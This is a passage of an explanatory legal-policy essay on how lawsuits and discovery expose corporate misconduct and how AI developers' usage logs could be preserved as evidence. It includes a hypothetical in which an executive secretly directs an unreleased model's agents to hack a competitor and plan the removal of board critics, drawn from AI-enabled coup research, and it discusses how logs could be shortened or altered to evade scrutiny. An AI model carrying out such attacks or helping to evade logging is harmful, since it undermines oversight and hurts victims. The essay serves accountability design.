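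| Meta's study of people who left Facebook | 2020 | 2025 | About 5 years | Effect on Meta's products unclear |
| Anthropic's pirated library | 2021 | 2025 | About 4 years | $1.5 billion settlement; Anthropic was already buying books |
| Meta's use of LibGen | 2022–2023 | 2025 | About 2 years | No clear change |

The delays are shorter for AI companies, but this may only be because the companies are too young to have hidden anything for 40 years.

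In most of these cases, outsiders also had some evidence before discovery began. The tobacco plaintiffs had leaked documents. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked research about teenagers in 2021, and many of the social media suits followed. Meta itself had published a paper listing a pirated collection of books among Llama's training data. The lawsuits then produced far more evidence, but they might never have started without these early disclosures.

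### Secrecy, cost and selective evidence

Confidential settlements are a serious objection to the claim that lawsuits expose company conduct, because the parties who know most can agree to tell nobody. Reuters reported in 2019 that judges had sealed evidence about public health and safety in about half of the 115 largest groups of federal product liability cases of the previous 20 years. Government agencies can also have an incentive to limit disclosure. Shapira argues that the Securities and Exchange Commission and large companies both benefit from quick settlements in which the company pays a large sum and less of the damaging information becomes public. He similarly argues that arbitration clauses may save one company money but deprive everyone else of information about how companies behave.

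Zambrano replies that secrecy preserves some of the benefit, because a company that knows its files will stay private may investigate itself more thoroughly. This is plausible if the company's leaders want to find the problem, but it would not help if the person responsible controlled the investigation. Limiting the secrecy would be better. Since 1990 Florida has barred its courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard, although few states have gone as far. How much the public learns also depends on when the parties settle. Anthropic settled after a judge had published his findings, while Kentucky's settlement with Purdue came before any trial and revealed almost nothing to the public.

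Discovery can also cost more than a case is worth. Zambrano cites a federal judge, Thomas Hardiman, who joked that he would abolish discovery in cases worth less than $500,000. The complaint is hard to assess because there is very little reliable evidence about what happens in discovery, as Lahav (2018) points out in *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse*. She thinks critics generalise from a few memorable cases and leave out the benefits to the public. Zambrano would compare the cost of discovery with the cost of an agency investigating the same conduct. That comparison is fair when an agency would otherwise investigate, but some lawsuits find nothing and don't save an agency any work.

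The benefits are also disputed. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* reviewed the empirical evidence in 2012 and called the record mixed. It found that the threat of liability had prompted some new safety measures, but that unpredictable awards were especially hard on new products whose risks were uncertain. AI companies could argue that their products face the same problem.

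Critics also worry about fishing expeditions, in which a plaintiff sues in the hope of finding something. Zambrano answers that private plaintiffs are often employees or competitors, who know better than an agency what to ask for. But a competitor may also want to read the records for its own benefit.

Lawyers choose exhibits that help them win, and journalists report only some of those. Shapira compared accounts of the Disney ruling and found that law firms told their clients about the legal rules, business newspapers emphasised the company's victory, and general newspapers emphasised the judge's criticism. Readers could come away with opposite impressions of the same ruling. Schwartz also notes that people who sue are a small and unrepresentative share of those harmed.

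Releasing more of the record is the most useful corrective. Anyone who doubts a quotation from a tobacco memo can look up the memo and the documents around it. The police agencies that Schwartz studied compared lawsuits with other records and had independent auditors read them. Publishing transcripts from an unreleased AI model would be harder, because a company could reasonably object to releasing them in bulk, but an auditor could read them in confidence.

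### Do lawsuits make companies keep fewer records?

If companies respond to lawsuits by writing less down, discovery will gradually have less evidence to find. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, describes a version of this problem in product testing. Someone who sues over a toxic product has to prove that it caused the injury, so a manufacturer has reason not to test its product, because the results may give plaintiffs the evidence they need. Wagner calls ignorance the rational choice, and reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals on the market. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, makes a similar argument about environmental law, which can impose extra regulation on companies that investigate the harm they do.

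The 80% figure does not prove that lawsuits were the reason, since testing also costs money and regulators often failed to require it. There is more direct evidence from inside particular companies:

- **Brown & Williamson.** In 1985 one of its lawyers proposed shipping scientific documents abroad as "deadwood", and advised that nobody should make notes about it.
- **Google.** A 2008 memo to staff cited its legal and regulatory disputes when it announced that internal chats would no longer be saved by default.
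- **GM.** Some employees told the lawyer who investigated the ignition switch that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any.
- **McKinsey.** In 2018 a senior partner at the consulting firm, which had advised Purdue, emailed a colleague about "eliminating all our documents and emails". He pleaded guilty to obstruction in 2025 and received six months in prison.
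- **Meta.** In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C. applied the crime-fraud exception to messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers.

These examples show that fear of lawsuits can reduce record-keeping, but not how often it does. They come only from companies whose efforts to limit their records left evidence. Nobody appears to have measured the number of records that companies in general have stopped making.

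However, Zambrano cites research by Érica Gorga and Michael Halberstam, who found that repeated demands for internal information had led American companies to improve their record-keeping and monitoring. Discovery can have this effect and still discourage companies from keeping candid records. A company has good reason to document that its board followed a careful procedure, since this helps in court, but less reason to keep records of a researcher's private doubts, which can only hurt its case.

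An AI developer's approvals and board minutes will probably outlast its logs of prompts and agent runs. The company needs recent logs to fix faults and detect intruders, so it is unlikely to stop making them. But it could lawfully delete them after 30 days if nobody had reason to expect a lawsuit. It could also keep the logs but decide not to search them, because a future plaintiff could request any record of misuse it found.

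Companies have less to gain from deleting records when the law requires them to keep them whether or not anyone sues. American securities brokers must preserve business communications, generally for at least three years. From late 2021, regulators fined financial firms more than $2 billion because staff had discussed business on personal phones and apps such as WhatsApp and the firms had not kept copies. The regulators did not have to prove what the missing messages contained or that anyone had meant to hide them. No federal law appears to impose a similar duty on AI developers to keep records of how their own staff use their models.

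## A worked case of an executive's secret use of an internal model

No American court appears to have dealt with an executive who secretly used an unreleased model to gain power, so the case below is hypothetical. It applies real rules, and its delays come from actual lawsuits, most of them involving AI companies.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that someone who wants to seize power has normally needed many helpers, such as soldiers, officials or engineers, any of whom could refuse or expose the plan. AI systems that can do the helpers' work remove that obstacle. The paper warns about a few people having sole access to the most capable systems, and about models secretly trained to serve one person. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next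 model and begin using it to consolidate power.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers log and monitor internal use. The hypothetical assumes that monitoring has failed, which leaves the logs.

### The facts and the timeline

Suppose an executive runs 200 unauthorised sessions on an unreleased model between day 0 and day 14. In those sessions, agents break into a competitor's servers and draft a plan to remove two critics from the executive's own board. On day 30, a colleague who has seen part of one transcript complains internally. The company later dismisses the colleague, whose lawyer sends a letter on day 120 threatening to sue. The colleague sues for retaliation on day 200.

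| Day | Event | If the company keeps logs for 30 days | If it keeps them for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | The executive runs 200 sessions | All exist | All exist |
| 30 | The colleague complains | The oldest are due for deletion | All exist |
| 44 | No event | The last session is gone | All exist |
| 120 | The lawyer's letter arrives | None has existed for 76 days | All exist |
| 200 | The colleague sues | None has existed for 156 days | All exist |
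| 365 | The case continues | None | Deletion would begin without a hold |

With 30-day retention, most of the logs would survive only if a hold followed the complaint almost immediately. If the executive's sessions were spread evenly, the company would delete the logs of about 14 sessions for each day of delay. If it took a week to suspend deletion, it would lose half the logs.

### Did the complaint create a duty to preserve?

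The duty to preserve begins when a company reasonably anticipates litigation. A colleague's complaint that the executive has broken into a named competitor's servers should be enough to trigger it, because the competitor is an obvious plaintiff even if the colleague never goes to court. A complaint that somebody is using too much computing power probably would not be enough, since an employee who complains is not necessarily about to sue. The colleague could make the risk of litigation clearer by naming the competitor, the model and the dates, and by asking the company in writing to keep the logs.

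The dismissal could also trigger the duty to preserve records, but if records are deleted after 30 days, the dismissal would have to come within two weeks of the complaint to save any of them.

If a judge decides that the duty began only with the letter on day 120, Rule 37(e) gives the colleague no remedy. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains that the rule creates no new duty and leaves the existing common-law duty in place. A court can impose a sanction under the rule only if a party breached that duty. On this view, the company owed the colleague no duty to keep the logs until day 120, so deleting them after 30 days was routine. The judge could not order even the milder measures meant to cure the harm, however badly the loss had hurt the colleague's case.

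A separate law that required the company to keep the logs would help somewhat. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, stresses that breaking such a law does not automatically breach the duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. But if the company knew about the law, usually obeyed it, and made an exception for one executive, a judge could infer that somebody meant to hide the logs. A judge might also find that a lawsuit was foreseeable if the plaintiff belonged to the group the law was meant to protect. Legislators could therefore strengthen a retention rule for AI developers by stating whom it protects.

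### What the colleague could prove without the logs

Even with the transcripts gone, the colleague could ask for computing bills, staff messages, an image of the executive's laptop and records of who had access to the model. The competitor's server logs could be particularly useful alongside a list of the executive's logins.

Suppose the executive's sessions covered a tenth of the hours in the fortnight, and the competitor recorded five intrusions. If the intrusions were unrelated to the sessions and came at random times, the chance that all five would happen during sessions is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. This figure is too low, because an unrelated attacker might keep the same working hours, and the intrusions might all belong to one attack. But a close match would be strong evidence that the sessions and the intrusions were connected.

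It would not show what the executive intended. He could say he was running an authorised security test that went wrong, and the colleague would have trouble refuting this without the prompts.

### How long the surviving records take to come out

Now suppose the company keeps logs for a year and issues a proper hold on day 120, so all 200 transcripts survive. The table applies the pace of real cases to the hypothetical suit. The rows are alternatives drawn from different lawsuits, so they should not be added together.

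| Event | Source of the estimate | Time after the suit | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order for early discovery | *Apple v. Liu* | 95 days | 295 |
| Deadline to produce under that order | *Apple v. Liu* | 109 days | 309 |
| Ruling on a motion to dismiss | *xAI v. OpenAI* | About 5 months | About 350 |
| Unsealing of evidence | *Musk v. OpenAI* | About 17 months | About 720 |
| Final order to produce the first 20 million logs | The copyright case against OpenAI | 740 days | 940 |
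| Trial | Federal median | 27 months | About 1,020 |

**Pleading.** The colleague would probably survive a motion to dismiss, since they know they complained, whom they accused and when they lost their job. They do not have to describe the contents of the other 199 transcripts. An arbitration clause would be a bigger danger, because it could move the whole dispute out of court.

**Production.** A retaliation claim often requires only that the employee reasonably believed there was wrongdoing. In response to the request for transcripts, the company could therefore concede that the colleague's belief was reasonable and argue that the transcripts no longer mattered. The colleague would answer that the transcripts show how much the executive had to lose, and so why he might have wanted the colleague dismissed. A judge could rule either way. The competitor would not face this argument, because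 its suit would be about the break-in itself.

If the judge found the transcripts relevant, the request would resemble Apple's more than the publishers' in the copyright case, because it concerns one person and two weeks of work and doesn't put customers' privacy at stake. But a company would fight harder over an unreleased model's transcripts than OpenAI did over an employee's use of ChatGPT, so day 309 is probably optimistic.

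The transcripts would not be privileged, but the company's investigation of the complaint might be. OpenAI took 74 days to overturn a ruling that it had waived privilege over its deletion of two datasets, and it did not have to produce the disputed messages in the meantime. The colleague's lawyers should request the transcripts separately from the investigation records, so that a privilege dispute over those records doesn't delay the transcripts.

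If an expert needed two hours to read each session, all 200 would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. The two sides' experts might also interpret the same transcript differently, with one seeing reconnaissance for an attack and the other seeing routine security research.

Even if the colleague's expert finished around day 380, the public might have to wait for unsealing until about day 720, nearly two years after the last session.

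A case against Uber shows how a settlement can keep an employee's accusations private. In May 2017, a lawyer for Richard Jacobs, a former Uber security employee, sent the company a 37-page letter alleging that it had spied on competitors and used disappearing messages to avoid leaving evidence. Waymo, a self-driving car company, was already suing Uber over stolen trade secrets. Uber paid Jacobs $4.5 million to settle, and Waymo learned about the letter only in November, after federal prosecutors told the judge about it. Jacobs backed away from some of the accusations when he testified, but the judge postponed the trial so that Waymo could investigate. In the hypothetical, a similar payment soon after day 120 could mean that no suit is ever filed.

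### Less favourable facts

If the executive controls the logs, a long retention period offers little protection. He could cut the period from a year to seven days on day 15, and the last session would be gone by day 21, before anyone complained. The code history might show the change, but a judge could punish the company for it only after finding that a lawsuit was already foreseeable, perhaps because the executive expected one.

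Deletion after the lawyer's letter would be far riskier for the company. A judge who found that the executive had acted on the company's behalf could tell the jury to presume that the transcripts were damaging, though the transcripts themselves would help the colleague more. If a complete copy survived elsewhere, the penalties for lost records would not apply, but according to *Rule 37(e)*, the judge could still punish the attempt under other powers.

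Classified work would make each stage harder because of the state secrets privilege and the need for security clearances. California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A complaint to the Defense Department's inspector general would probably be more useful than a lawsuit, since the inspector general's staff can hold clearances and do not need standing. But those staff work within the department that may be benefiting from the project.

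A damages suit is too slow if the break-in is still under way, so the competitor could ask for a temporary restraining order that suspends the executive's access and preserves the logs. Under Rule 65, a judge can grant one without hearing from the company if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow. Such an order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the company agrees to a longer one. The competitor has standing but may not know who attacked it. Someone has to put it in touch with the colleague, who knows the facts but was not harmed by the break-in, and confidentiality agreements may make the colleague hesitate.

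Prosecutors could move faster. Under the Stored Communications Act, they can require a cloud provider, without first asking a judge, to preserve a customer's existing records for 90 days, and they can renew the demand for another 90. If the colleague reported the break-in to prosecutors on day 30, a demand sent that day and then renewed could protect the provider's records until day 210. It would not cover prompts stored only on the AI company's own machines.

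### Do current laws require these logs?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on advanced AI, but none of these laws appears to require a developer to keep the executive's prompts.

California's law sets only one explicit retention period, which requires a developer that redacts a safety document before publishing it to keep the unredacted information for five years. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and they would include an executive's secret sessions only if someone had already discovered the sessions.

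The California law also requires large developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director whom a report accuses. That exception would help keep the complaint from the executive. But the first monthly update might not come until day 60, and the first quarterly report might not come until day 120. Both dates are after the last deletion on day 44, and the law does not require the company to preserve any logs in the meantime.

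The colleague might not qualify for the channel. It covers reports of "catastrophic risk", which for a cyberattack means a risk that a model acting without meaningful human oversight will cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. An attack by agents that the executive closely supervised could therefore fall outside the definition. The channel also covers violations of the law itself, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a company promised in its framework to keep internal logs for a year and didn't, only the attorney general could seek a penalty, of up to $1 million.

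New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026) describes the version the governor first signed, which required developers to keep their safety protocols, and records of any revisions, for as long as they deployed a model plus five years. Legislators have since replaced that text with the one in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which copies California's five-year rule for redacted information. The new text also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. It gives private parties no right to sue over violations, so the colleague could not enforce it.

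The EU's AI Act comes closest to a rule about usage logs. It requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically (European Commission, *Article 12*). Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (*Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* gives the same minimum for organisations that use such systems.

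But a system is high-risk mainly because of its intended purpose, such as screening job applicants or acting as a safety component in a machine. A general-purpose model that an executive uses against a competitor would not normally qualify, and the Act may not cover it at all. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act can apply once a company puts a system into service internally, and that the exemption for systems used solely for scientific research is narrow. Testing and development before that point do not trigger the Act. The Act is therefore more likely to cover an agent that staff use for everyday work than an experimental model that only a few people can access.

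*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply it were not ready on time. The European Commission had originally proposed delaying the duties for many high-risk systems until as late as December 2027.

A six-month retention period would also be barely long enough in the hypothetical. The logs would still exist at the time of the lawyer's letter on day 120. But if the colleague had sent no letter, and nothing else had prompted a hold, the logs of the last session would have been deleted around day 197, three days before the suit.

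### Keeping records that a court can use

A company could adopt most of the measures in the table on its own, or a legislature could require them. Judges and litigants control the last three.

| Measure | Effect in the hypothetical | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One-year minimum retention | All 200 transcripts survive until the suit | A larger archive that hackers can steal and litigants can demand |
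| Tamper-evident logs | Reveal that somebody changed or removed a transcript | Engineering work, without recovering the missing text |
| A copy held by an outsider | Survives if the executive wipes the company's systems | Another organisation has to protect the company's secrets |
| Sessions tied to a named person | Lawyers search 200 sessions, not millions | Closer surveillance of staff |
| Automatic hold after a complaint | Protects most transcripts from day 30 | Work on unfounded complaints; a risk of alerting the accused |
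| Subpoena to a cloud provider | Shows computing use and network traffic | Legal fees, usually without obtaining any prompts |
| Expedited discovery | Could bring production forward to about day 309 | Rushed searches before the judge has tested the claim |
| Neutral examiner or special master | Someone independent checks what the company holds | Fees, and possibly another round of objections |

Storage is the smallest part of the cost of retention. If 1,000 employees produced 5 million one-megabyte sessions a year, the archive would grow by five terabytes a year. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a full year's sessions would cost about $100 a month. Long agent runs could make the archive a thousand times larger, but a frontier developer could still afford $100,000 a month. The more serious objection is that somebody could steal the archive, which might include instructions for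 dangerous experiments. Encryption and strict limits on access would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

A tamper-evident log usually relies on hashes, short codes that a program calculates from a piece of data. Each entry's hash is calculated from its own text and from the previous entry's hash:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

If the executive rewrites entry 50, its hash changes, and so does every later one. He could recalculate them all, but anyone outside the company who already had a recent hash could detect the change by comparing the two. If the company sent its latest hash to an outsider every night, he would have less than a day to alter the record unnoticed. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the transcripts, and 5 million of them at 32 bytes each would take only 160 megabytes, so the company could keep them for decades. If a copy of a transcript was later found on the executive's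 laptop, an expert could check it against the old hash.

The method cannot reveal a session that the company never logged. The company could make unlogged sessions harder to run by configuring the model to start only after the logging system confirms that it is recording. Engineers would understandably resist this requirement, because an outage in the logging system would stop everyone's work.

A copy held outside the company would protect against more of these failures. The US Securities and Exchange Commission long required brokers that stored their records electronically to appoint a third party with independent access, who promised to give the regulator the records if the broker did not. In 2022 the commission let brokers appoint one of their own senior executives instead. That would be the wrong choice here because the executive with access might be the one under suspicion, though it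 may be adequate for ordinary record-keeping. An AI company could give encrypted copies to a third party and keep the key with a court-approved custodian or divide it among several directors.

*Rule 37(e)* points out that a party with a contractual right to obtain records from someone else generally has control over them. If the AI company's contract with the outsider gives it that right, the colleague could demand the copy from the company directly, and a judge could punish the company for letting the outsider delete it. Courts have sanctioned a party whose records disappeared after it stopped paying a storage provider. The same reasoning could apply to a cloud provider's records if the AI company's contract entitled it to them, though a company that owns its data centres may have no such provider.

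Logs also need to identify people. A dozen users might share a research account, and one agent may launch another under the name of an automated service. Each session's log should therefore record the person who logged in, the account that approved the access, and the session that launched it, if any. Employees would reasonably dislike a permanent record of every exploratory question. Requiring a written reason for each search of the logs, and logging those searches, would partly address that objection.

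An automatic hold is the cheapest remedy for this timeline. Any complaint about misuse of a model could trigger a freeze on the accused person's logs within a day, under the authority of someone who does not report to the accused. Copying 200 transcripts costs almost nothing, even if the complaint is mistaken. The company's lawyers might worry that a hold would look like an admission that they expected a lawsuit, but freezing logs after every such complaint would weaken that inference. The hold still depends on a colleague noticing the misuse within a month, so it can't replace longer retention.

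### Neutral examiners and special masters

A judge who doubts the company's account of its logs can have a neutral expert or a special master check it. Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, both sides may question the expert under oath. Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a special master for pretrial matters that the available judges cannot handle effectively and in good time. A dispute over an AI company's logging system could well qualify.

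Judges have long used neutral examiners. In *Playboy Enterprises v. Welles* (1999), Playboy wanted deleted emails from the computer of Terri Welles, a former model. A California court planned to appoint an expert, serving as an officer of the court, to copy her hard drive. Her lawyer would then review whatever the expert recovered, withhold privileged material and produce the relevant emails, so Playboy would not search her private files itself.

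In the hypothetical, the judge could ask the examiner to determine which accounts could open the model between day 0 and day 14, whether anyone changed a logging or retention setting, whether the session numbers have gaps, and whether the transcripts match the hashes held outside the company. The examiner would need direct access that neither the executive nor his team could filter. Before the colleague's lawyers received anything, the company could object to disclosing privileged or dangerous passages.

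Finding an examiner who was both competent and neutral would be harder, since even outside evaluators may depend on developers for access to models. A digital forensics specialist working with an academic AI researcher might suffice, as long as both disclosed their ties to the companies.

A special master's decisions can also cause delay. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the district judge must decide objections to the master's factual findings afresh, but defers more to the master's procedural rulings. In *Waymo v. Uber*, prosecutors had already revealed the existence of the letter from Jacobs's lawyer by the time a special master concluded that Uber should have handed it over.

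An examiner who charged $1,000 an hour for 400 hours would cost $400,000. A frontier developer could easily pay this, but paying half of it could ruin a dismissed employee. When a judge divides a special master's fees, Rule 53 requires the judge to consider each side's means and how far one side is more responsible for the need to appoint a master. A judge could therefore make the company pay the whole bill if its contradictory statements about the logs had made the appointment necessary.
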